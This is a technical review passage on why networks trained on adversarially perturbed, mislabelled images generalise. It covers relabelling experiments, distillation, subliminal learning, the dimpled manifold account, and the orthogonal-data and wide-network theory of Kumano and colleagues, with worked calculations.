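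The next table gives the share of successful perturbations with a score below 0.10 for three CIFAR-10 networks under targeted L∞ attacks. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* is a training method that keeps the loss low even if the network's weights change slightly.

| L∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
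| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Bugs are common when the limit on perturbation size is very small and almost disappear when it is larger. Crawford and colleagues estimate that fooling an ordinary network by changing the shared patterns takes an average L2 perturbation of 0.38, so the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used is large enough to do this for many pictures. For an adversarially trained network the average is 1.61, which helps explain why a new network learned so little from perturbations made with one trained this way at the same limit.

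Sharpness-aware minimisation made bugs rarer but did not change the 0.38 figure, which suggests that bugs and shared patterns are separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues also applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training the source. Afterwards, ordinary perturbed pictures kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label in 85.7% of cases.

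The score is a limited test of the feature hypothesis. It measures whether similar networks react to a perturbation, but four networks with the same architecture and training data could share a flaw and react to a pattern that doesn't occur in nature. It also counts any change in their answers, even one away from the target class. The relabelling experiments supply the missing evidence because they test new networks on clean photographs. Crawford and colleagues add that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale, so the cut-off of 0.10 is a matter of convenience.

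### Wrong labels chosen by a model

A network can also learn from unperturbed pictures that are all mislabelled. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy. He relabelled the 50,000 training pictures with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 it had misclassified. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

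The wrong labels helped because a model had produced them. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could work. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes learns to connect green with "frog", which correctly classifies many real frog photographs. Random wrong labels would not have this effect, since horses on grass would be labelled "ship" as often as "frog".

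Wallace describes this as *distillation*, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Each wrong label reveals something about how the teacher classifies pictures. He argues that perturbation learning is also distillation. In both cases, the student learns from pictures paired with the teacher's outputs. In his experiment, the labels came from the teacher and the pictures stayed the same. In the relabelling experiments, the experimenters chose the labels at random or by a fixed rule, then used the source classifier to change the pictures until it gave those labels.

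Two more of his experiments suggest that the training pictures can have very little to do with the task:

- He trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these clothes and labels classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing pictures to match the brightness and contrast of MNIST.
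- He gave 32 random points in a square random labels of two kinds and trained a small network to fit them all. He perturbed the points until the network changed its answers, then trained a second network on the perturbed points with the wrong answers as labels. It classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

The second result is harder for the feature hypothesis to explain, because random labels have no natural classes behind them and the perturbations could only carry information about the first network's decision boundary. But the example is very small. Random guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right about once in a hundred tries, and all the points lay in two dimensions.

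Engstrom and colleagues offer three replies. First, perturbation learning works between different architectures, so they argue that the student must be learning the same features as the teacher and can't be copying its internal numbers. Second, they argue that a modest number of labelled points can determine a linear classifier but not a deep network, which has far more freedom. Finally, they use Nakkiran's perturbations to show that matching the teacher's answers is not enough. The source classifier gave the attached label to about 99% of those pictures, yet the students learned nothing useful about clean photographs.

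The two explanations seem compatible, since distillation describes how information gets from the source classifier to the new one, and the feature hypothesis describes what that information is. A source classifier that has learned real patterns from natural photographs can pass them on, but one that has memorised random labels can pass on only those. Wallace's results still remove one argument for the feature hypothesis, because good accuracy after training on only wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the perturbations were needed or that they contain anything.

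### Learning from a teacher's answers on noise

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a form of distillation in which a student model acquires abilities from outputs that seem unrelated to them. Kitkana and Arora reproduced the handwritten-digit version of the experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026).

The teacher and student were small networks with identical starting values. Each had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student then trained on 60,000 images of random noise, only to match the teacher's other three outputs. It never saw a digit or a digit label during training, but over 100 runs it classified an average of 55.28% of MNIST test digits correctly, with accuracy ranging from 26.31% to 76.04%.

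The explanation depends on gradients. Let g be the gradient of the student's loss on the noise images and h the gradient of its loss on real digits, which it never uses in training. A small step of length α along −g changes the loss on digits by about

−α · (g · h),

where g · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If this sum is positive, learning to match the meaningless outputs also improves the student's digit recognition. Kitkana and Arora found that it was positive on 78% of training steps, though the two gradients were almost perpendicular on average. When they removed the part of g that pointed along h, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the teacher's three outputs as well as before.

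Both this experiment and perturbation learning give a new network useful abilities through data that looks meaningless to a person, but the new networks start from different kinds of values. According to the theory of Cloud and colleagues, subliminal learning happens when the student's starting values are close enough to the teacher's. The student's ten digit outputs get no training, so they are useful only if the layers below them change much as the teacher's did. In perturbation learning, the new network starts from its own random values, often has a different architecture, and trains its class outputs directly. Subliminal learning therefore can't explain why perturbation learning works.

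Researchers don't yet fully understand the digit experiment either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a constant shift in their internal activity. That explanation does not apply to the digit networks, because training only the constants added at each unit left their accuracy close to 10%.

### The dimpled manifold account

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains perturbation learning by the shape of the decision boundary. Natural pictures lie on or near a surface, or *manifold*, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as the space of all possible pictures. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface and then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that each training picture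 ends up on the correct side.

The shortest path across the boundary then leaves the surface at roughly a right angle. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and look like noise, since moving away from the surface doesn't lead toward natural pictures of the target class.

Shamir and colleagues explain perturbation learning with a two-class example, cats and guacamole. In the example, the surface is a flat sheet at height 0, and the network classifies images above its decision boundary as "cat" and those below it as "guacamole". The boundary passes one unit below the cats and one unit above the guacamoles. An attack moves each picture two units, so it ends up one unit past the boundary.

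| Original picture | Clean height | First network's boundary | Perturbed height | New label | Second network's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | −1 | −2 | "guacamole" | −1 |
| Guacamole | 0 | +1 | +2 | "cat" | +1 |

A second network trains on the perturbed pictures with their new labels. Its boundary first moves toward these pictures, then bends to pass one unit from each, on the side facing the original surface. It ends up almost where the first network's boundary was, so a clean cat at height 0 lies above it and gets the label "cat". This doesn't require the perturbation to contain any pattern found in natural cats. Shamir and colleagues present their account as a simpler geometrical interpretation that doesn't necessarily contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

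But the second boundary doesn't have to bend like this. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the displaced pictures, with a wider margin on both sides. Clean pictures would then lie on the boundary, where the classifier could give them either label. The explanation works only if the boundary bends to follow the displaced pictures.

Random relabelling is also hard to explain on this account. In the two-class example, cats always move down and guacamoles always move up, so each region of the surface shifts in one direction. With random targets, similar cats move in different directions, so the second boundary has no single displaced surface to follow. Random relabelling should therefore work less well than deterministic relabelling, but in practice it works better. The account also does not obviously cover perturbations added to random noise, which does not lie near the surface of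 natural pictures.

Nakkiran's perturbations are even harder to explain this way. They also move each picture a short distance across the first network's boundary, and the pictures have the same new labels, so a second network should recover that boundary, but it did not. A defender could reply that the only directions away from the boundary that matter are those to which separately trained networks all respond. But then the explanation depends on shared patterns, much as the feature hypothesis does.

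Measurements of real boundaries support the account's claim that boundaries lie close to natural pictures. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest path from a CIFAR-10 picture across the boundary, then repeated the search at right angles to every direction already found, for up to 50 directions. The boundary stayed close throughout, and its distance increased slowly and smoothly. But a flat boundary could account for only one of these directions, because every direction at right angles to the shortest path runs parallel to it. Ten classes allow only nine such boundaries around a picture, so real boundaries must be more curved than a gently dimpled sheet suggests. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the short directions lead away from the surface of natural pictures.

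### Features for other learning methods

The relabelling experiments all use supervised learning, in which the network trains on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. (This is not the team that studied pretraining.) They tested three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

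- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- Diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10, using the method from Ilyas and colleagues that copies a source classifier's internal response to another photograph. They trained a network on each version with each training method, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation and tested that classifier on clean pictures. The *relative usefulness* of the features is this accuracy divided by the accuracy obtained when the network is trained on ordinary pictures.

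With contrastive learning, relative usefulness was 0.433 for the non-robust set and 0.791 for the robust set. Across all four methods, including supervised learning, the lowest values were 0.307 for the non-robust set and 0.791 for the robust set. In the supervised experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the two sets had been almost equal, at 0.823 and 0.854. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method. They compare these features to a *backdoor*, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to the training pictures of one class.

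Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. Perturbations that fooled one supervised network often fooled others with different architectures, but not networks trained by contrastive learning, even when the architecture was the same. Attacking the contrastive objective still reduced classification accuracy, from 78.51% to 70.31% with the standard objective and to 33.20% with a simplified version. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.78%.

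The backdoor comparison fails on clean test data. Backdoor marks don't occur there, so a network that had learned only such marks would do no better than guessing. The networks in the relabelling experiments do much better.

The scores may also be low because each picture in the non-robust set still shows its original object, which has nothing to do with the new label. A method that ignores labels will probably represent that visible object rather than the faint pattern added to it, and the noise used in diffusion training may well hide the pattern altogether. The robust set avoids this problem because its pictures visibly resemble the class in their labels. So the experiment shows that label-free methods mostly fail to pick up these patterns, but the patterns may still predict the class in natural data, which is all a feature needs to do to count as useful.

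Li and colleagues' other results suggest that different training methods rely on different patterns. When they computed the non-robust pictures from a contrastive network, starting from random noise, new contrastive networks trained on those pictures reached 60.02% accuracy, but supervised ones reached only 18.71%. The original contrastive network had evidently learned patterns that help to classify clean pictures, although it had trained without labels, but most of those patterns were of little use to supervised networks.

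### What the tests exclude

Goh's experiment rules out leaked robust features as the explanation for the results with deterministic relabelling, where these features lower accuracy. They could still explain part of the results with random relabelling.

Nakkiran's perturbations show that not every adversarial perturbation carries class features. They also show that a new network can fail to learn about clean photographs even when the source classifier agrees with every training label. This second finding counts against both the simplest form of the distillation explanation and Shamir and colleagues' version of the dimpled manifold account. Wallace's experiments show that successful training on wrong labels doesn't establish that the perturbations contain features. The evidence for those features has to come from comparisons in which only the perturbation changes, such as the 62.0% and 11.3%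 that Crawford and colleagues measured under random relabelling.

All these tests are consistent with a narrower form of the feature hypothesis. When the limit on perturbation size is large enough, ordinary attacks on a supervised classifier add patterns that also occur in clean photographs of the target class, and other supervised networks can learn to use them. Neither leakage nor shared starting values can account for all of this learning. The tests are also consistent with distillation as a description of how the patterns reach the new network. They don't settle whether these patterns matter to anything other than supervised networks, and Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they do.

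## A formula that separates the two effects

Accuracies from training experiments combine the effects of the wrong labels and the perturbations. In the earlier of their two papers, Kumano and colleagues derived a formula for a simple network, with separate terms for the mislabelled pictures and the perturbations. The formula depends on a theorem that describes such a network after very long training.

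### A network with a flat decision boundary

The network has one hidden layer of m units and computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩).

Here ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The function φ, called a leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Half of the output weights aⱼ are fixed at 1/√m and the other half at −1/√m, so training changes only the wⱼ. The two classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the network's prediction is the sign of f(x).

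Training follows *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and never stops. The N training pictures must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. If R_min and R_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest pictures, the largest inner product between two different pictures can be at most

γ³R_min⁴ / (3N · R_max²).

Under these conditions, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved that the network's answer on any input z is the sign of

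Σₙ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where yₙ is the label of picture xₙ and each weight λₙ lies between 1/(2R_max²) and 3/(2γ²R_min²). The sum is linear in z, so the decision boundary is flat, even though the network could represent a curved one. Each training picture pushes the answer toward its own label, in proportion to its inner product with z.

The proof starts from earlier results on the direction in which gradient flow settles. That direction is a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that satisfy yₙf(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training picture. At such a point, each hidden unit's weights are a combination of training pictures. Because the pictures are nearly orthogonal, the others contribute too little to bring any one picture's yₙf(xₙ) up to 1, so every picture needs a positive coefficient. All units with a positive aⱼ then become identical, as do all those with a negative aⱼ, and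 the difference between the two kinds gives the flat boundary. Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient flow reaches this solution from any starting point.

The weights λₙ are often nearly equal. If the pictures are exactly orthogonal and all have length √d, where d is the number of values in a picture, the condition yₙf(xₙ) = 1 makes every weight equal to 2/((1 + γ²)d). A follow-up paper, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), describes the boundary as a nearly uniform average of the training pictures, each multiplied by its label. This description also applies when some of the labels are wrong.

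### The perturbation as a sum of training pictures

Kumano and colleagues apply the theorem twice, first to the source classifier and then to the new one. With training pictures xₙ and labels yₙ, the source classifier has a linear boundary, so the gradient is the same at every input and points along

u = Σₖ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σₖ λₖyₖxₖ‖,

where the double bars denote L2 length. The strongest perturbation of length ε toward a target label tₙ is therefore

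ηₙ = ε tₙ u.

One step is enough to find the perturbation, and more steps would not change its direction. Every picture gets the same pattern, added if the target is +1 and subtracted if it is −1.

The pattern is a weighted sum of the training pictures, with the +1 class counted positively and the −1 class negatively. The feature hypothesis therefore holds in this model. The pattern would still look like noise if there were many pictures. With 1,000 orthogonal pictures of equal length, the cosine of the angle between the pattern and any one of them is about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction.

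This attack targets the boundary, whereas projected gradient descent targets the network's output. Kumano and colleagues show that attacking the output gives a different weighted sum of the same pictures. They had to attack the output in their experiments because the weights λₙ are impractical to compute. They also treat L0 attacks, which keep only the pixels where the sum is largest, and L∞ attacks, which keep only the sign of the sum at each pixel.

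### Substituting the perturbation into the boundary

The new network trains on the pictures xₙ + εtₙu with labels tₙ. If these pictures are still nearly orthogonal, the boundary theorem applies again, with new weights that can be written λ′ₙ. The new network's answer on z is the sign of

Σₙ λ′ₙtₙ⟨xₙ + εtₙu, z⟩ = Σₙ λ′ₙtₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + ε(Σₙ λ′ₙ)⟨u, z⟩.

The target label appears twice in the perturbation's contribution, once as the training label and once in the direction of the perturbation. Since tₙ² = 1, it drops out. Perturbations toward +1 and −1 therefore reinforce each other, while the contributions of the pictures themselves keep their wrong labels. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives Theorem 4.1 of Kumano and colleagues, in which the answer is the sign of T₁ + T₂, with

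T₁ = Σₙ λ′ₙtₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σₙ λ′ₙ

T₂ = ε · Σₙ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / ‖Σₙ λₙyₙxₙ‖.

T₁, the effect of the mislabelled natural pictures, is a weighted average of the inner products between z and the training pictures, each multiplied by that picture's target label. T₂, the effect of the perturbations, is a fixed number times ε times the source classifier's boundary function. The sign of T₂ is always the source classifier's prediction for z. If T₂ is larger than T₁ in absolute value, the new network agrees with the source classifier on z, even if its training labels look wrong.

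T₂ grows in proportion to ε, so large perturbations would restore the source classifier's boundary completely. But all the perturbed pictures contain the same pattern u, with one sign or the other, and a strong pattern makes them too similar for the boundary theorem to apply. Kumano and colleagues find that this restricts ε to the order of √(d/N).

### How the two terms grow

To compare the terms on large datasets, Kumano and colleagues let N and d increase. They give all inputs a length of order √d and set ε to the largest order allowed. Θ(g) means a quantity grows at the same rate as g, up to a constant factor, and O(g) means it grows no faster than g.

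| Test input | Target labels | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly similar to all training pictures | Fixed | Θ(d/√N) | Θ(d/√N) |
| Weakly similar to all training pictures | Random | O(d/N) | Θ(d/√N) |
| A multiple of one training picture | Fixed | Θ(d/N) | Θ(d/N) |
| A multiple of one training picture | Random | O(d/N) | Θ(d/N) |

For an input weakly similar to all the training pictures, each inner product is about d/√N. If the target labels are fixed, the terms of T₁ can all have the same sign, so their average is also about d/√N. If the labels are random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the average shrinks by a further factor of √N. The labels drop out of the perturbation term, T₂, so it doesn't shrink. This is consistent with the higher accuracy found in experiments with random relabelling.

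With fixed labels, adding data makes both terms grow at the same rate. Kumano and colleagues take this as evidence that perturbation learning is feasible on large datasets, because the mislabelled pictures do not come to dominate. But which term is larger still depends on the constant factors, which the notation omits.

Theorem 4.2 turns the random case into a statement about predictions. As N and d increase, the new network and the source classifier give the same answer on z with probability at least 99.99%, unless z meets both of these conditions:

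- It is strongly similar to at least one training picture, with an inner product of order d.
- Its inner products with the other training pictures add up to no more than order d in absolute value.

Such exceptions include a training picture x₁, the sum of a few training pictures, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and x₁ with a tiny constant, of order 1/N, added to every pixel. On these inputs a single wrong label can outweigh the perturbations, because too few other labels enter the average to cancel it. Test sets usually leave out near-copies of training pictures, so Kumano and colleagues expect most test inputs not to be exceptions.

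### A worked example

Numbers show what the growth rates hide. The following calculation applies the formula to an invented dataset and does not come from the paper. Suppose that N = 1,000 training pictures are exactly orthogonal, that each has d = 10,000 values and length √d = 100, and that all the weights are equal. Take the test input

z = Σₙ yₙxₙ / √N,

which also has length 100. It is weakly similar to every +1 picture and equally dissimilar to every −1 picture, so it is a clear member of the +1 class. Let a be the average of yₙtₙ, which is 1 if every target label is the original label and −1 if every label is flipped.

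Each inner product ⟨xₙ, z⟩ equals yₙd/√N, so the two terms are

T₁ = a · d/√N = 316a

T₂ = ε√d = 100ε.

With fully flipped labels, T₁ is −316, and the perturbations outweigh it only if ε is above 3.16. With random labels, a is typically about 1/√N, or 0.032, in size and can be positive or negative. Even when this chance imbalance makes T₁ negative, T₁ is only about −10, so an ε above 0.1 is enough to outweigh it. If the pixel values are all 1 or −1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by 0.001.

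Now take the training picture x₁ as the test input, and suppose that its original label is +1 and its target label −1. Only one inner product is not zero, so

T₁ = −d/N = −10

T₂ = ε√(d/N) = 3.16ε.

The perturbations again need an ε above 3.16, whether the other labels are random or flipped.

| Test input | Target labels | T₁ | T₂ | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly similar to all pictures | All flipped | −316 | 100ε | 3.16 |
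| Weakly similar to all pictures | Random, typical imbalance the wrong way | −10 | 100ε | 0.10 |
| One training picture, wrongly labelled | Random or flipped | −10 | 3.16ε | 3.16 |

The orthogonality condition limits which of these cases the theorem covers. The inner product of two perturbed pictures can reach 2ε√(d/N) + ε², and with γ close to 1 it must stay below about d/(3N), or 3.33, so ε can be at most about 0.49. With fully flipped labels, the two parts of the inner product partly cancel, which raises the limit to about 0.58. If the weights are equal, the theorem therefore covers the random case but not the flipped one.

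With flipped labels, the perturbations outweigh the natural data only if ε > √(d/N), but the condition allows ε to be at most 0.18√(d/N). This limit is too low by the same factor for every N and d, so a larger dataset would not help. With random labels, the range between the minimum ε required and the maximum allowed grows with √N.

The limit also depends strongly on γ. At γ = 0.5 it falls to about 0.07, and an ε of 0.1 is allowed only if γ is at least about 0.58. The inequality in Theorem 4.1 is stricter because it uses a cruder bound that has to hold for any data. Here it would allow an ε of only about 0.03, even with the most favourable γ.

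### Unequal weights under random relabelling

In this example, the weights are exactly equal for the source classifier. They are also exactly equal for the new network when all the labels are flipped and the classes are the same size, because all the pictures are then equivalent. With random labels the weights are only approximately equal, and a direct calculation shows that the small differences matter a great deal.

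Let γ approach 1, so that the network becomes a linear classifier that answers with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. After endless training, its output on every training picture equals the target label exactly:

tₙ⟨w, xₙ + εtₙu⟩ = 1, and therefore ⟨w, xₙ⟩ = tₙ(1 − ε⟨w, u⟩).

The bracket is the same number for every picture, and it is positive as long as ε is below 3.16. So the classifier's output on each clean training picture is the target label times a constant. Both w and u are combinations of the training pictures, so w is a positive multiple of Σₙ tₙxₙ. Training on the mislabelled pictures without any perturbations would have given the same boundary.

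The formula for T₁ and T₂ still holds, but the weights λ′ₙ cancel the benefit. If a picture's target label matches its original label, the perturbation strengthens a pattern the picture already has, so the picture needs slightly less weight to reach the required output. If the label was flipped, the picture needs slightly more. At ε = 0.1 these adjustments are only about 3%, but they always favour the wrong labels, so over 1,000 pictures they lower T₁ by about 100ε, the full size of T₂. The sign of the chance imbalance a then determines the network's answer on z, and the network is right about half the time.

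For γ below 1 the cancellation is incomplete. If half of each class keeps its original label, a fraction

(1 − γ)² / (2(1 + γ²))

of the perturbations' effect survives. At γ = 0.5 this is 10%. With the largest permitted ε, the surviving effect is about 0.65, far below the typical chance imbalance of 10. The surviving effect gains on the imbalance as N grows, but even with the most favourable γ it would take more than 200,000 orthogonal pictures to catch up.

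This exposes a gap in the proof of Theorem 4.2. Kumano and colleagues bound T₁ with an inequality for sums of independent random terms. The target labels are independent, but the weights λ′ₙ depend on all of them, so the terms in the sum are not independent. In this example, T₁ is of order d/√N when ε is as large as allowed, whereas the proof concludes that it is of order d/N. The theorem's final claim may still be true, since it concerns N growing without limit at a fixed γ below 1. But the calculation removes most of the support the formula seemed to give for datasets of ordinary size.

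The cancellation depends on two features of the model. The first is that training continues indefinitely. A linear classifier that starts from zero gives all the training pictures equal weight in its first step, so the equal-weight results describe a briefly trained classifier better than a fully trained one. The second is that the carriers are the source classifier's own training pictures, so the perturbation is a combination of carriers. This isn't true of noise carriers, which Kumano and colleagues used in their numerical tests of the theory.

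### Fully flipped labels

Flipping every label is the two-class version of deterministic relabelling. In the worked example, the formula for any test input then becomes

T₁ + T₂ = (ε/√(Nd) − 1/N) · Σₙ yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩.

The sum on the right is the source classifier's boundary function, up to a constant. The new network therefore gives every input the opposite label to the source classifier's when ε is below √(d/N), and the same label when ε is above it. The boundary theorem covers only the first case. On this account, deterministic relabelling should fail completely, yet Ilyas and colleagues measured 43.7% accuracy with it on CIFAR-10.

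Kumano and colleagues address this case in an appendix, with an extra assumption. They split each picture into a robust part and a non-robust part and assume that parts of different pictures are nearly orthogonal. They also assume that the source classifier uses only the non-robust parts, so its boundary function is

Σₙ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ^non, z⟩.

The perturbation is then a weighted sum of non-robust parts alone. They state that, for a test input weakly similar to all the non-robust parts, this boundary function has order √N, while the corresponding sum for the mislabelled pictures has order 1. On a large dataset, the perturbations would therefore influence the classifier's decision more than the mislabelled pictures would.

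They give no derivation for the second rate, and it doesn't hold in the orthogonal example. Suppose the non-robust part makes up a share β of each picture's squared length and is orthogonal to the robust part. Both sums then grow in proportion to β√N for a test input that combines the non-robust parts, each multiplied by its original label.

The assumption can still help the perturbations in a different way. For β = 1%, the next table gives the ε needed to overcome fully flipped labels, again calculated directly from the formula.

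| Test input | New network uses | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust parts only | Whole pictures | 0.32 |
| Whole pictures | Whole pictures | 31.6 |
| Whole pictures | Non-robust parts only | 0.32 |

The orthogonality condition now allows ε up to about 2.2, which is enough for two of the three cases. The appendix covers the first, in which the test input contains no visible content. For a real photograph, which contains both parts, the result depends on what the new network uses. A small perturbation is enough if the network ignores the robust parts, but if it learns from whole pictures, the flipped labels on the visible content outweigh the perturbations.

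The explanation therefore requires matching assumptions about the source classifier and the new network. Neither assumption follows from the boundary theorem, which gives every part of a picture its full weight, so the explanation rests on experimental evidence that trained networks rely more on non-robust features. They can't rely on these features alone, since the visible content clearly influenced the new network in Ilyas and colleagues' deterministic experiment.

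### Real data against the assumptions

Perturbations in real experiments are much larger than the theory permits. Kumano and colleagues note that ε is usually of order √d in practice, but their conditions limit it to order √(d/N). For example, an L∞ limit allows an L2 length proportional to √d. The ratio is √N, or about 224 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Larger perturbations should help T₂, but the boundary theorem does not guarantee the formula for them.

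The orthogonality condition fails even for unperturbed pictures. For 50,000 pictures of equal length, it requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be at most 1/150,000. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values each, and among 50,000 vectors with that many values, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.017 in absolute value. Real photographs are much further from orthogonal than this minimum, partly because pixel values between 0 and 1 give nearly every pair a large positive inner product.

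Frei and colleagues show that random high-dimensional data can meet the orthogonality condition, but only if d grows roughly as N². For 1,000 random pictures with γ close to 1, each picture would need roughly 200 million values, which is why the worked example had to assume exact orthogonality. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) proves when such networks fit noisy labels and still generalise, and it needs d to grow only in proportion to N. However, it uses a different loss and does not give the explicit weighted sum that Kumano and colleagues rely on. Their later work on wide networks drops the orthogonality condition.

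If frog pictures are nearly orthogonal to one another, a network can fit each wrong label through directions that belong to that picture alone. In real data, frogs share visible features, and random relabelling pairs those features with conflicting labels, which gives the perturbations an advantage. The orthogonal model leaves out this advantage, which may be one reason real networks learn so much more from perturbations than the calculation above suggests.

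Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the training examples' contributions to the source classifier's boundary function do not largely cancel. Specifically, |Σₙ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩| must grow as fast as the sum of the absolute values of its terms. The test input in the worked example fully satisfies this condition because every training picture pushes the source classifier toward +1. If z instead combines the same pictures with random signs, then with equal weights T₂ shrinks to about 3.16ε, while T₁ is still about 10 under random relabelling, so the perturbations typically need an ε of about 3 again. The assumption is reasonable for inputs that are easy for the source classifier, but it excludes ambiguous ones.

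The idealised training procedure seems less of a problem. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) proved that leaky ReLU networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on nearly orthogonal data approach a similarly simple solution, in which all training pictures have the same normalised margin. The leaky activation may matter more, because Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may not be linear with a plain ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A linear boundary can also be inaccurate. Their theorem applies even to two-class data they describe on which any linear classifier gets half the test inputs wrong.

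Finally, the formula covers only two classes. With two classes, random relabelling leaves about half the labels correct, a much larger share than with ten. If only wrong classes are allowed, every label switches to the other class, so the random relabelling that Kumano and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments has no two-class equivalent.

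## Theory for wide networks and any data distribution

Real photographs are far from orthogonal, so the formula with T₁ and T₂ does not strictly apply to them. In their later paper, Kumano and colleagues allow the pictures to have any distribution, but assume that the network has very many hidden units and that its weights hardly change during training.

### Lazy training

The source classifier again has one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It computes

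f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ),

where φ is a ReLU or a leaky ReLU and there are m hidden units. The entries of wⱼ start as random numbers with variance 1/d and the biases bⱼ with variance 1, and training changes both. The output weights aⱼ are random, with variance 1/m, and stay fixed. The new classifier g has the same form but its own random starting values. Gradient flow trains f for a time T_f and g for a time T_g.

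The main theorems use an unusual loss, the identity loss −y · f(x). Its slope is constant, so every training image has the same weight throughout training, however well the network already fits it.

For an input of length √d, the number entering a hidden unit is typically about 1 in size at the start of training. The gradient for each unit's weights is proportional to aⱼ, which has size about 1/√m. Inner products between inputs are at most of order d, so after training for a time T, the number entering the unit has moved by at most about dT/√m. If m is much larger than (dT)², this movement is tiny, and nearly every unit that was on at the start is still on at the end. Researchers call this *lazy training*. The network's output can still change a lot, because m small movements add up to a change of order dT.

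The theorems therefore require m to exceed d²(T_f + T_g)², up to constant and logarithmic factors. For 784-pixel images and training times of 1, that is about 2.5 million hidden units. Fewer may be enough with a loss whose slope falls as the fit improves, such as the logistic loss.

| | Orthogonal-data theory | Wide-network theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Perturbation | Computed from the boundary function | One gradient step on the loss |
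| Perturbation size | At most of order √(d/N) | Any |
| Training time | Endless | Any |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU, no biases | ReLU or leaky ReLU, with biases |
| Width | Any | Above order d²(T_f + T_g)² |

The wide-network theory covers only L2 perturbations, whereas the earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues also covers changes to a few pixels.

### A perturbation as a weighted sum of training pictures

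Theorem 3.3 gives the direction of the perturbation rₙ computed for picture xₙ. With high probability, it is parallel to

(T_f/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ,

where ξₙ is a remainder whose length does not grow with d, except through logarithms. The factor Φ depends on how similar the two pictures are. For a ReLU network, it is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit is on for both. For pictures of length √d, this works out at 1/2 if they are identical, 1/3 if they are orthogonal and 1/4 if they are opposites. The weights therefore differ by at most a factor of two. The perturbation is close to the average +1 picture minus the average −1 picture, with slightly more weight on pictures that resemble xₙ.

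The proof sketch has four steps:

1. The gradient of f at xₙ is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the hidden units that are on for xₙ. (With a leaky ReLU, the others also count, with weight γ.)
2. Each wⱼ is its random starting value plus what training added. Because the units don't switch, training added (aⱼT_f/N) times the sum of yₖxₖ over the pictures for which unit j is on.
3. The starting values contribute a sum of many small random vectors. For a ReLU network its length is about 0.7, whatever the dimension. This is the main part of ξₙ.
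4. In the part that training added, the coefficient of yₖxₖ is T_f/N times the sum of aⱼ² over the units that are on for both xₙ and xₖ. As m grows, that sum approaches Φ(xₙ, xₖ).

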